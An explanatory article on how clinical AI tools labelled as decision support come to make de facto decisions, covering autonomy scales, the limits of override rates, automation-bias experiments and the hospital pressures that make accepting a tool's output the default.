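# How clinical AI sold as decision support comes to make the decisions, and what unvalidated confidence scores have to do with it

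## When does advice from a clinical AI tool become the decision?

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician information or recommendations about a particular patient and leaves the decision to the clinician. Older systems work from fixed rules. Newer ones learn patterns from past records and images, and some run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. California's Assembly Bill 1979, which takes effect in January 2027, defines the AI version as any AI system whose predictions, classifications, recommendations or analyses aid decisions about diagnosis, treatment or the timing of care, according to the law firm Sheppard's summary, *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (2026). The definition excludes software that books appointments or sends reminders.

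Clinical AI tools give their output in several forms. An alert interrupts the doctor, for example with a dose warning when they order a drug that the kidneys clear for a patient whose kidney function is falling. A risk score is a number that updates in the background, such as a 30% chance that a patient on the ward will develop sepsis, the life-threatening condition in which the body injures itself while responding to an infection. An image flag marks a scan, for instance with a box around a possible nodule on a chest X-ray. A language model answers in free text. *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* (Pan, Liu and Liu, 2026) gives the example of a physician in a busy clinic who uses such a tool to summarise a patient's history and list possible causes of breathlessness. The summary reads well but omits a recent change of medication. Many tools also attach a confidence score, a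 number or label for how sure the tool is or how likely a condition is. The score is of little use unless it matches how often the condition occurs, a property called calibration.

Regulators judge a tool by its intended use, the purpose for which its maker labels and sells it. The US definition of a medical device covers software "intended for use in the diagnosis of disease or other conditions", or in their treatment or prevention (quoted in Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*). A 2016 law excluded some decision support from that definition, according to the Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). One condition is that the maker does not intend clinicians to rely primarily on the recommendation, so labelling a tool as advisory can affect how it is regulated. The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA)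 notes that people generally see decision support as lower risk when a clinician stands between the tool and the patient, and it wants the heaviest scrutiny for systems that act on patient data without a clinician.

Intended use describes a plan, but a busy doctor may use the tool differently. Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025) go further in *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making*, calling "decision support" a misnomer. They argue that developers mostly train these tools to imitate human decisions, so the doctor receives a finished conclusion that competes with their own. Their argument is about design, not about how doctors were observed to use the tools, but it shows why calling a tool "decision support" doesn't settle whether its advice becomes the decision.

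### A test for de facto decisions

A clinical AI tool makes the de facto decision when its output settles what happens to the patient, even though a human formally decides. This is the case if the clinician would have treated the patient differently given a different output, and could not realistically have refused the output.

Many tools split a patient's course into fixed intervals and make a separate prediction for each. Sokol and colleagues describe two patients, one deteriorating and one recovering, whose measurements coincide at some moment. Both get the same score, though the first will soon need critical care and the second is ready to go home. A doctor who has followed both patients will treat them differently. If a doctor treats them the same because their scores match, the score has made the decision.

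A clinical AI tool has to change some patients' treatment to be worth buying, and this alone does not make it the decision-maker. Blood tests change treatment every day, and nobody says the laboratory made the decision. The tool's advice becomes the decision when the clinician cannot refuse it, and a "reject" button is weak evidence that they could. To refuse, a clinician needs time to look at the case, some information that did not come from the tool, and the authority to depart from the output without being punished. Pan and colleagues define physician autonomy along these lines, as an accountable capacity to question, accept, modify or override what the AI produces. They name three things that can displace it: automation bias (the tendency to accept an automated output, or the absence of one, over contrary evidence), the amount of work checking takes, and institutional pressure to defer.

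Habit can remove a doctor's chance to refuse the tool's advice as thoroughly as a rule can, because a doctor who no longer opens the chart before signing has no basis for refusing. Omissions are worse, because the physician in the breathlessness case cannot reject a gap in the summary that she does not know about. Both parts of the test are matters of degree, and sensible people will disagree about some cases, such as a doctor who has forty seconds and half the chart.

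Drift in use is the gradual move from using a tool as advice to using it as the decision, and usually nobody chooses it. It is a change in people and their routines, unlike data shift, in which the patients or records change and the model no longer fits them. Drift in use can happen even when the model performs exactly as it did on the first day.

The drift from advice to decision starts from something like the routine physicians described in *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025), an interview study of explainable AI. All but one said they would read the patient's summary information first, then check their thinking against a medical algorithm, and only then look at the AI recommendation, as a final check. One called using the AI "pretty low stakes, as long as you are still using your brain". The physicians were describing how they would use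 an interface that researchers showed them, and nobody observed them using it on a busy night. The order matters because a doctor who reads the recommendation first, and the chart afterwards if there is time, is using the same software as a starting point rather than a final check.

### Open autonomy is something else

Some tools act alone because someone with the authority to allow it has done so. In Utah, a pilot programme lets an AI system renew prescriptions for 192 common drugs. A physician oversees the first 250 renewals, and after that no human reviews individual ones, according to Technology Networks' *Autonomous AI Prescription Renewals Raise Clinical and Legal Concerns*. UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in 2025, works within tighter bounds, giving insulin-dose instructions to adults with type 2 diabetes. Clinicians set the targets and limits, and the system can withhold advice or tell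 the patient to seek help, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*. Jia, Evans and Porter (2025), in *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, propose letting the algorithm decide alone for a defined subset of patients and serve as decision support for the rest.

US government policy now leans towards giving AI a larger role in clinical decisions. In November 2026, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, which runs the largest public insurance programmes, published a roadmap for what the administration calls clinical super intelligence. The roadmap is non-binding, starts with low-risk uses, and outlines payment models in which AI would lead parts of care, according to National Law Review's *CMS Releases Expansive Clinical Super Intelligence Roadmap*.

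Each of these tools rests on an identifiable decision with a scope and an owner, whether or not the tool is safe or lawful. The American Medical Association built its October 2026 framework for AI agents around the same idea. As Kallur summarises it in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, clinicians should identify a tool's intended use, define its permitted actions and the oversight it needs, and expand its authority only with evidence. When a tool drifts from giving advice to making decisions, its authority grows without anyone having checked the evidence.

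### The five levels, and what they leave out

*From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) offers a scale for sorting these arrangements. Each level applies to one task and its action within one workflow rather than to a whole product, so a single language model in a hospital's record system may have several levels at once.

| Level | What the tool may do | What a human does | Illustration |
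|---|---|---|---|
| A0, informational support | Present information | Decides and acts | A summary of past laboratory results |
| A1, advisory decision support | Estimate or recommend | Decides and acts | A sepsis risk score |
| A2, human-confirmed execution | Prepare an order that is ready to go | Authorises that order for that patient | A drafted prescription awaiting approval |
| A3, bounded delegated action | Act within set limits | Sets the limits, without approving each case | Prescription renewal in Utah |
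| A4, adaptive autonomous management | Manage care over time and adapt | Supervises the system | A hypothetical system that keeps revising a patient's blood-pressure treatment |

The boundaries between A1 and A2 and between A2 and A3 matter most. At A2, the tool begins to prepare actions that the hospital's systems can carry out. Decision2Care, the agent in *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026), works at this level. It proposes an order, with a record of the evidence and the probability it assigned to each option, and a clinician approves, modifies or rejects the order. At A3, clinicians no longer approve each case.

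The best-known scale of this kind is Sheridan's, which runs from level 1, where the user has full control, to level 10, where the machine acts without informing anyone. *Exploring trends and autonomy levels of adaptive business intelligence in healthcare*, a systematic review, describes the levels in between. At level 5 the system carries out its preferred action if the user approves; at level 6 the user has a limited time to veto it. On Liu and Liu's scale, that small change would move the system from A2 to A3, because the action then goes ahead if the user does nothing, and no human has authorised the case.

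Liu and Liu set a tool's level by its authority to execute. They also record how much the tool influences decisions, but only to describe the arrangement. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* follows much the same convention. A highly capable system can hold little delegated authority under it, as long as a clinician must approve before anything happens. This is a reasonable way to build a scale, because a hospital can write down a permission and audit it, whereas a tool's influence may differ between two doctors on the same shift.

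The drawback is that a tool's level stays the same when doctors change how they use it. Suppose a hospital installs a sepsis score at A1. In the first month, doctors examine the patient and form a view before looking at the score. A year later, they order antibiotics whenever the score passes a threshold and examine the patient afterwards. Nobody has altered the software or its permissions, and the tool still cannot release an order, so it remains at A1 even though its score now determines who gets antibiotics.

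Advice from a clinical AI tool can become the decision even in high-stakes tasks. Pan and colleagues sort tasks into tiers and place chemotherapy dosing among those a hospital may never delegate, where the AI may supply only information or options. They also describe a system that drafts a plausible chemotherapy dose for a patient with failing kidneys but may miss recent dose adjustments. If an oncologist signs that draft without reading it, the tool has determined the dose, even though its official role is still limited to information and options.

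The definition is stricter at A2, where Liu and Liu require authorisation to be explicit, informed and specific to the case. A click on "approve" is explicit and concerns one patient, but it is not informed if the user hasn't read what they are approving. On a strict reading, a tool whose users approve everything unread does not meet the conditions for A2 and in effect operates at A3, without the limits and monitoring that a hospital would want before granting A3 openly. Their paper is a viewpoint, and they say that others still have to test whether independent raters would agree on the levels and whether using the levels affects care.

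### Why the override rate cannot settle it

If a tool's formal level cannot reveal a drift from advice to decision, hospitals can check the log of what clinicians did with each output. An override is a human decision that differs from the tool's output. *SimClinician* (2025), a simulation testbed for psychologists who work with AI, allows three responses to advice: accept, override or defer. Hospitals can count these easily, but a low override rate could mean either that the tool is good and staff rightly agree with it, or that staff have stopped checking.

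We cannot tell how well clinicians catch a tool's errors from how often they agree with it, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a tool is wrong on 100 of 1,000 cases. Team A catches 80 of the errors and team B catches 20, and neither overrides a correct output. Team A therefore agrees with the tool in 920 cases (92%) and team B in 980 (98%). These rates look similar, and a manager might even prefer the higher one, but team B adopts 80 errors, four times as many as team A.

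A hypothetical team C catches 20 errors, like B, but also overrides 60 correct outputs. If each case has two possible answers and only one is right, overriding a correct output produces a mistake.

| | Overrides | Agreement | Tool errors adopted | New errors | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone | 0 | 100% | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Team A | 80 | 92% | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Team B | 20 | 98% | 80 | 0 | 80 |
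| Team C | 80 | 92% | 80 | 60 | 140 |

Teams A and C have the same override rate, but one removes four-fifths of the tool's errors and the other does worse than the tool alone.

The arithmetic behind the table is short. Let *e* be the share of cases on which the tool is wrong, *c* the share of those errors that clinicians catch, and *f* the share of correct outputs that they override. Then

agreement = 1 − *e* × *c* − (1 − *e*) × *f*

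With *e* at 10% and *f* at zero, agreement must be between 90% and 100%, however careful the team is. With a better tool, wrong on 1% of cases, the range shrinks to between 99% and 100%. The agreement rate therefore becomes less informative as the tool improves, which is also when people have most reason to relax. A team that catches every error the better tool makes overrides 1% of its outputs, half of team B's rate, so a low override rate alone doesn't prove either drift or safety.

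A hospital needs to measure separately how often clinicians depart from the tool when it is wrong (*c*) and how often they do so when it is right (*f*). This requires a standard outside the tool, such as later test results or a blind second reading. The hospital must apply that standard to accepted outputs as well as overridden ones, because the accepted outputs include the errors that clinicians adopted, and this is laborious. A random sample of 100 cases from the example would contain about ten tool errors, of which team A would catch about eight and team B about two. For the tool that errs on 1% of cases, finding ten errors takes about 1,000 cases.

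Even these two numbers don't measure the tool's influence. Team B's doctors may have adopted 80 errors because they followed the tool, or they might have made the same 80 mistakes without it. To find out which, researchers have to record clinicians' judgements before they see the output, or compare those clinicians with colleagues who work without the tool. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) notes that a test of advice quality on old records, with no clinician involved, in effect simulates a tool that decides alone or a doctor who follows it uncritically. A developer's accuracy figure from such a test therefore describes a use that the advisory label rules out.

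Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, object to scoring clinicians on whether they accept or reject AI advice. Doctors often rely on a recommendation only in part. They may follow one element and drop the rest, or a wrong diagnosis may prompt them to order a test that turns out to help the patient. A log of accepts and overrides can therefore miss both a doctor's independent thought and the influence of advice the doctor overrode. The tool's place in the workflow also matters, since a recommendation that appears after the doctor has entered an order can hardly have shaped it. Sivaraman and colleagues would still measure reliance where appropriate, but in realistic settings, for example by having radiologists write their diagnoses as free text, as they would for a real patient.

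That objection applies to the example above, which assumes that answers are clearly right or wrong, but it does not make the override rate a reliable measure. The rate is still useful for prompting questions, and Pan and colleagues include it in routine monitoring. If overrides fall from 8% to 2% while the tool and the mix of patients stay the same, the staff may have learned to leave correct outputs alone, or they may have stopped catching the wrong ones. Somebody has to review the cases where staff accepted the output to find out which happened.

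## What do clinicians do when the tool is wrong?

Hospitals struggle to measure how many of a tool's errors clinicians catch, but researchers can show clinicians deliberately wrong advice and record who follows it. In these experiments, wrong advice leads many clinicians towards wrong answers. How many depends on their experience, the task and what the researchers compare them with.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) separates two kinds of mistake. A commission error is adopting a wrong output, as when a radiologist recalls a healthy woman because the software marked her mammogram. An omission error is missing a problem because the tool did not flag it, as when a radiologist misses a tumour that the software left unmarked. Most of the experiments with planted errors test for commission errors.

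### Acting on wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks, with suggestions from what they presented as an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists graded 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones.

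These figures compare performance with correct and wrong suggestions, so they don't show how the radiologists would have done alone. The 60-point gap for inexperienced readers combines the help from good suggestions with the harm from bad ones. Those 11 readers had on average only five months' experience with mammograms, according to the trade outlet Diagnostic Imaging. The very experienced group's results are more worrying, because they still misjudged more than half of the wrongly labelled cases.

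A larger trial from the same year did measure how accurate clinicians were without AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians had to judge whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung disease. Without AI they were right about 73% of the time, according to Malcom and Smith's article for the University of Michigan, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Predictions from a reasonably accurate model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points. Predictions from models deliberately trained to be biased, for example to give anyone aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia, lowered it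 by 11.3 points.

The two figures give a rough idea of how much bad advice a hospital can afford. Suppose a share *p* of patients gets predictions like the biased models' and the rest get predictions like the accurate one's. Then

average change in accuracy = 2.9 × (1 − *p*) − 11.3 × *p*

This reaches zero when *p* is 2.9 / 14.2, or about 20%. If more than about one patient in five got the biased kind of prediction, clinicians would do better without AI. This calculation assumes that clinicians would react to each kind of prediction as they did in the trial, whatever the mixture.

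Explanations did little to help clinicians when the model was biased. The Hospitalist reports that 226 of the clinicians saw a heatmap with each prediction, showing the parts of the chest X-ray on which the model had based it, and 231 saw no explanation. With the accurate model, clinicians who saw heatmaps gained 4.4 points in accuracy. With a biased model, clinicians did not recover the lost accuracy, even though the heatmap could highlight something irrelevant, such as low bone density in an elderly patient. Jabbour told Malcom and Smith that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating.

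Explanations may add little even when the tool helps. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions and to 88.5% with a visual explanation added, but this further gain was not statistically significant.

Experience gave more protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery wall, on 20 brain scans, once with AI marks and once without. Some of the marks falsely flagged harmless features. Inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of the scans with false marks unremarkable when reading without AI, but only 23.3% when they saw the marks. Moderately experienced readers went from 60.0% to 46.7%, while very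 experienced readers stayed at 63.3%. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, but unlike in the mammography experiment, the same people also read the same scans without help, which gives a direct comparison.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a trial of automation bias in which wrong model advice misled physicians despite their training in AI literacy. That result alone doesn't show whether the training helped.

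### Learning from results

A doctor who follows bad advice might eventually notice that patients are not responding as the tool predicted. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two experiments with 223 physicians. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly labelled half of the patients as high in sensitivity to a new drug and half as low. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and then immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

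The labels did not predict recovery. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered with or without it. At the end, physicians rated how well the drug worked for each group on a scale from 0 to 100. The correct rating is the recovery rate with the drug minus the rate without it, which is 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

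| Experiment and AI label | Patients treated | Expected recoveries, treated or not | Physicians' rating | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug works, "high" | 89.3% | 65% | 69.5 | 50 |
| Drug works, "low" | 55.7% | 48% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Drug useless, "high" | 78.3% | 70% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Drug useless, "low" | 36.8% | 70% | 47.2 | 0 |

The recovery column follows from the average treatment rates, and it helps to explain why the first group of physicians did not notice that the labels were wrong. They withheld a working drug from 44% of the "low" patients, so fewer of those patients recovered. To a physician who looked only at who got better, the label would have seemed correct, although the physician's own decisions had produced the difference. To spot the error, physicians had to compare treated patients under both labels, who recovered at the same rate.

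That explanation fails for the useless drug, because both groups recovered equally often. But these physicians had given the drug to more "high" patients, so they saw about 16 treated patients recover under that label and about eight under the other. They may have counted the successes without asking how many patients recovered without the drug. Vinas and colleagues call this a causal illusion, in which people overestimate a treatment because they often see treatment and recovery together.

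Only the first experiment measured physicians' attitudes to AI. It found no detectable difference between physicians who trusted the AI and those who thought it unreliable in how likely they were to follow its labels.

These physicians have a reasonable defence. They knew nothing about the disease, had no patient history to consult, and nobody told them whether the system had passed any tests. Doctors are trained to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to, and Vinas and colleagues accept that the results cannot fully separate bias from sensible deference. But deference explains the treatment decisions better than the ratings, because the physicians still rated the useless drug well above zero after watching 60 outcomes. In practice, outcomes often appear weeks later in another doctor's clinic, which makes them harder to learn from.

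### Errors that nobody planted

Planted errors may be cruder than the mistakes of real software. Rosbach and colleagues avoided this problem by studying the errors of a working model. They asked 28 pathology experts, just over half of them with more than 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, they repeated the task with the model's estimate on the screen. The model was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. The researchers attributed the errors to data shift, because the images came from several datasets and the model had been trained on only one.

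The experts' estimates were closer to the truth on average when they had the model. Direct DNA sequencing needs at least 25% tumour cells, and a sample with too few can produce a false negative result, which may lead to the wrong treatment. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, the expert crossed that threshold to the model's side. But only 29 of these changes corrected an error, while 38 replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one.

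Rosbach and colleagues report the 38 cases as an automation bias rate of about 7%, close to the 6% to 11% in earlier medical studies. The rate seems low compared with the mammography results, but it is a share of all 560 estimates, including those where the model was right. The share must be higher among cases where the expert had been right and the model was wrong. However, nobody repeated the task without the model, so some of the 38 switches may be ordinary variation between two readings by the same person.

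A clinician can also move towards a tool's number without adopting it. This is anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to a piece of information seen early. Researchers often measure the movement as the weight of advice:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (tool's estimate − first estimate)

An expert who first says 20%, sees 40% from the tool and settles on 30% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues used a regression across all the cases to estimate these weights, and found 0.55 for the experts' first estimates and 0.44 for the model's. Giving about half the weight to independent advice can be rational, so the figure alone doesn't prove bias. But the experts still moved towards the model when its estimate was poor, although less than when it was good.

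Experts relied more on the model under time pressure. With a ten-second countdown, the weight they gave the model rose from 0.41 to 0.48, and the weight they gave their own judgment fell from 0.57 to 0.50. Harmful switches made up 19 of 280 estimates both with and without the countdown, but the resulting estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with it and 19.4 without it. Nineteen cases per condition are too few to support a firm conclusion about that difference, and a countdown poorly reproduces the pressure of a long list of waiting samples.

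More experienced experts relied less on the model. Experts felt surer of their estimates when they had AI support, and those who felt surer with it also relied on it more. A clinician's certainty is therefore weak evidence that they have checked the output independently.

### What the tool does not flag

Omission errors, in which a clinician misses something the tool failed to flag, are harder to study in these designs because the model always gives a percentage or a category. Researchers need a detection tool that sometimes misses something, and cases where a clinician could have found it. Sánchez reports that readers' accuracy fell sharply in a study where the AI missed a cancer, but warns that the evidence of harm comes from small or weakly designed studies.

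When the tool misses a tumour in daily use, it puts no mark on the scan for the doctor to reject, so an override log would not record the miss.

Researchers can look for such errors in breast screening, because some of the cancers that radiologists miss are found before the next round. These are called interval cancers. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. Sánchez reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, a difference that could be due to chance. AI-supported reading also found more cancers at screening, 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0, and specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared, did not fall.

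If radiologists had widely stopped looking where the AI flagged nothing, and the AI had missed many cancers, we would expect more interval cancers. The trial makes that combination unlikely for this tool in this programme. It does not show how radiologists behaved when the AI was wrong, because a good enough tool can improve the overall result even if nobody catches its errors.

### Good advice left unused

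Clinicians also reject advice that would have helped them. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement by five radiology societies, calls this algorithmic aversion and lists it as a risk alongside automation bias. A hospital that worries only about over-reliance may end up with doctors who ignore a useful tool.

In a well-known 2024 trial, researchers gave 50 physicians up to six written cases, either with access to GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, or with conventional resources alone. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports a median score of 76% for physicians with the model and 74% for those without it. Sánchez reports that the model alone scored 92%. Many of these physicians would have scored higher if they had copied its answers.

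We can't conclude that the physicians saw the right answers and rejected them, because a chatbot's answer depends on the question, and a physician who types in only part of the case may never get the answer that the full case would have produced. The trial shows under-use in the broad sense that the model's ability did not carry over to the physicians' scores. Later results are somewhat better. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a second randomised trial of GPT-4 that found a modest improvement, and other work in which language models seemed to help more when physicians had AI training or the model was part of a collaborative workflow.

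Experts in the pathology experiment also under-used the model. Rosbach and colleagues found them reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their first assessment, whether or not the model was right. This reluctance protects patients from the model's mistakes but also harms them when the model is right. It fits with the anchoring result, because an expert can move halfway towards the model's estimate and still stay on the same side of 25%.

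Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, tried to measure both how often physicians trust wrong answers and how often they fail to trust correct ones. Three physicians ranked the answers that three AI systems gave to 315 cases: OpenAI's o3 with tools such as literature search, o3 without those tools, and the older GPT-4o. The researchers counted a first-place ranking as trust. Physicians ranked o3 with tools first in 23.9% of the cases it got wrong and lower than first in 4.6% of the cases it got right. For o3 without tools, the figures were 27.4% and 52.9%.

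The ranking method automatically produces some of the 52.9%, so the figure is weaker evidence of aversion than it looks. Only one answer can come first, so if two are correct, the physicians must "distrust" one of them. If all three are wrong, one wrong answer must still come first. The result on visible tool use also comes from ranking three answers, not from making a decision about a patient. The physicians' preference for o3 with tools doesn't prove that its answers were good. It was correct in only 34.9% of the cases, and 49 of its 154 first-ranked answers were wrong.

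When asked, clinicians tend to predict that physicians will act independently of the tool. *Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In*, a systematic review, found 18 studies in which 64% to 86% of respondents said physicians who disagreed with an AI recommendation would follow their own judgement or consult a senior colleague. In most of the experiments above, a good number of clinicians behaved differently from these predictions.

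Reviews of the whole field are more favourable to AI than the planted-error experiments are. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026) reviewed 140 studies, 87 of which compared clinicians working with AI against clinicians working alone. The clinicians with AI did better in 76 of those 87, on whatever the study measured. Strong and colleagues warn against reading this as an average effect, because the outcomes differed widely and few studies followed patients. They also cite an analysis of 52 clinical studies, which found that AI could improve clinicians' performance but that teams seldom outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone. Most teams therefore gain from the AI but still get some cases wrong that the clinician or the AI alone would have got right.

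### From test cases to patients

Experiments with planted errors are good at showing whether wrong advice changes clinicians' answers, because the researcher chooses which advice is wrong and can use random assignment or repeated readings to rule out most other explanations. These experiments are a poor guide to how often patients come to harm, because the researcher also sets the tool's error rate. In the mammography experiment, 12 of 40 suggestions were wrong. In *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses*, a trial of an AI-generated list of possible diagnoses, the list lacked the correct diagnosis in 8 of 16 cases.

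If *e* is again the tool's error rate and *c* is the share of its errors that clinicians catch, clinicians adopt 1,000 × *e* × (1 − *c*) errors in every 1,000 cases. If they catch a fifth of the errors, they adopt 240 when the tool is wrong on 30% of cases and eight when it is wrong on 1%. Researchers can estimate *c* in an experiment, but a hospital needs its own figure for *e*.

Even *c* may not carry over. A reader who meets a wrong suggestion once a month has fewer chances to become suspicious than one who meets a wrong suggestion in every third case, and may catch a smaller share. Test sets also contain far more disease than a normal working day. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used a set in which half of the mammograms came from women with cancer, to study how such a high rate and AI support affect radiologists. In the Swedish trial,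 standard reading found cancer in one woman in 200.

Other features of the experiments probably exaggerate the problem. Doctors in a clinic can examine the patient, order another test or ask a colleague, and their mistakes have consequences. *Do as AI say*, an experiment on how physicians respond to advice, acknowledges that a web-based tool captures little of that risk and that it used only a few cases, eight in all. Its sample also leaned towards less experienced physicians, who may depend more on advice.

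These experiments are also too short to show how clinicians' use of a tool drifts over time. Participants had no queue of patients waiting and had not spent a year seeing mostly correct outputs. The mammography experiment began with ten correct suggestions, which imitates that experience only on a small scale. A single session can show that clinicians are susceptible to following a wrong output, but researchers would have to observe them at work to see whether they get into the habit of not checking.

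Evidence from real consultations is scarcer and, so far, less alarming. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial comparing physicians who had help from a chatbot called PreA with physicians who did not. A classifier did little better than guessing at telling the two groups' clinical notes apart, and the researchers found no significant differences in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, test orders or treatment plans. They take this as strong evidence that physicians were not simply adopting the chatbot's content. The result makes wholesale copying less likely, but the notes would look equally similar if the chatbot mostly suggested what physicians would have written anyway, and an average over all consultations can hide the few in which the chatbot was wrong.

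## What in a hospital's organisation turns advice into a default?

In everyday practice, waiting patients, screen design, monitoring by managers and the threat of a lawsuit can all make it easier for doctors to accept a tool's output than to refuse it, even if they don't especially trust the tool. The evidence is uneven. Several experiments have tested how jurors judge doctors who disagree with AI, and one study of colonoscopies suggests that doctors may find less on their own after working with it. The effects of screen design, staffing and monitoring are plausible, but the argument for them relies mostly on reasoning about incentives.

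### Seeing the output first

Whether a radiologist reads a scan before or after seeing the AI's findings may depend on how the department set up its software. The physicians in the interview study described earlier expected to look at the AI's findings last, but they couldn't do that if the scan opened with the AI's mark already on it. The department may have a good reason for this setup, such as moving suspected brain bleeds to the top of the reading list.

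Forming an opinion before seeing the AI's output seems to give doctors some protection against being swayed by it. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, a survey of 65 radiologists who read scans remotely, 33 said they trusted the AI when it agreed with their own interpretation. Only two said they trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression. These radiologists had reason to be wary, since fewer than a fifth thought false alarms were rare enough to be acceptable. The survey also recorded attitudes rather than decisions. The pathologists in Rosbach and colleagues' experiment had formed their own estimates first too, and the model still swayed them. Neither study directly compared forming an opinion before seeing the AI's output with forming one afterwards.

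### The cost of refusing

Suppose a sepsis tool drafts an order for antibiotics. The doctor can accept the draft with one click but has to write a reason to refuse it. The hospital sensibly wants the reasons so that it can find the tool's errors. But if a doctor gets 40 drafts in a shift and each reason takes two minutes to write, refusing eight of them takes 16 minutes, while accepting all 40 takes almost no time. Checking the drafts takes even longer, because the doctor has to open the chart before knowing which ones to refuse.

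The easier click can also lead doctors to ignore a tool. In *AI in clinical documentation*, an opinion essay by a medical student, Rai (2026) recalls that a generation of physicians learned to click past warnings in electronic records without reading them. Dismissing those warnings was the easy response, but the easy response to a drafted order is to accept it, so the same doctors could neglect one tool and over-rely on another.

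Advice about lawsuits can add to the paperwork of rejecting the software's recommendation. Bizcommunity's *Why ChatGPT can’t get you out of a medical malpractice claim* tells doctors to keep detailed notes whenever they disagree with it. The article also asks them to record why they agreed, which would even out the burden but add a note to every case.

### Staffing that counts on the time saved

*Establishing new boundaries for medical liability* (Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto, 2025) describes a hypothetical clinic that buys a fast and accurate AI tool. The clinic stops asking its doctors for full assessments and has them check the tool's suggestions instead. Because checking takes less time, the clinic also assigns each doctor more patients. The doctors then have so little time per case that most of them probably accept whatever the tool suggests.

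Suppose a doctor in a six-hour clinic sees 18 patients for 20 minutes each, and the tool cuts the time per patient to ten minutes. If the clinic keeps the list at 18, the doctor has three spare hours to fully assess patients whose output looks doubtful. If the clinic raises the list to 36, there is no spare time, and a doctor who gives six doubtful cases the full 20 minutes finishes an hour late. Disagreeing with the tool now keeps other patients waiting, so the doctor has a reason to accept its output even though nobody has told them to.

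Giorgetti and colleagues make an argument but give no data on how many clinics behave this way. The experiment with a ten-second countdown supports one step of the argument, since the pathologists relied more on the model when they had less time. The system may also save less time than a hospital expects. In the survey of remote radiologists, 22 of the 65 said the extra time they spent on false alarms outweighed the system's benefits. If a department had cut staff because it expected faster reading, its remaining radiologists would then have less time per scan than before.

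### Records of disagreement

Hospitals have good reason to log overrides, but managers can also use the log to see which doctors override the tool most often. If a manager asks only those doctors to explain themselves, agreeing with the tool becomes the safer choice for every doctor, even though no rule requires it.

Monitoring overrides could lead managers to punish the wrong people. In the earlier example, team A had four times as many overrides as team B because it caught more of the tool's errors, so a manager who looked only at the log would question the team that was protecting patients. How much this monitoring changes doctors' behaviour probably depends on how managers use the numbers. Later sections cover more concrete cases, drawing on nurses' accounts of working under alerts and an insurer's length-of-stay targets for its own staff.

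Some records of radiologists disagreeing with the AI could also end up in court. *Radiologist burnout*, an article on how AI affects the profession, notes that some institutions keep the AI's findings permanently with the images. If a radiologist misses a tumour that the software marked, the patient's lawyer may be able to show that mark to a jury.

### How liability rewards agreement

Under US malpractice law, physicians generally remain liable for negligence even when AI was involved, according to AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026). Hospitals may share the risk, depending on the facts, and vendors have limited exposure. Being liable should encourage doctors to think for themselves, but a doctor who worries about a lawsuit also has to guess how a jury would view a disagreement with the AI.

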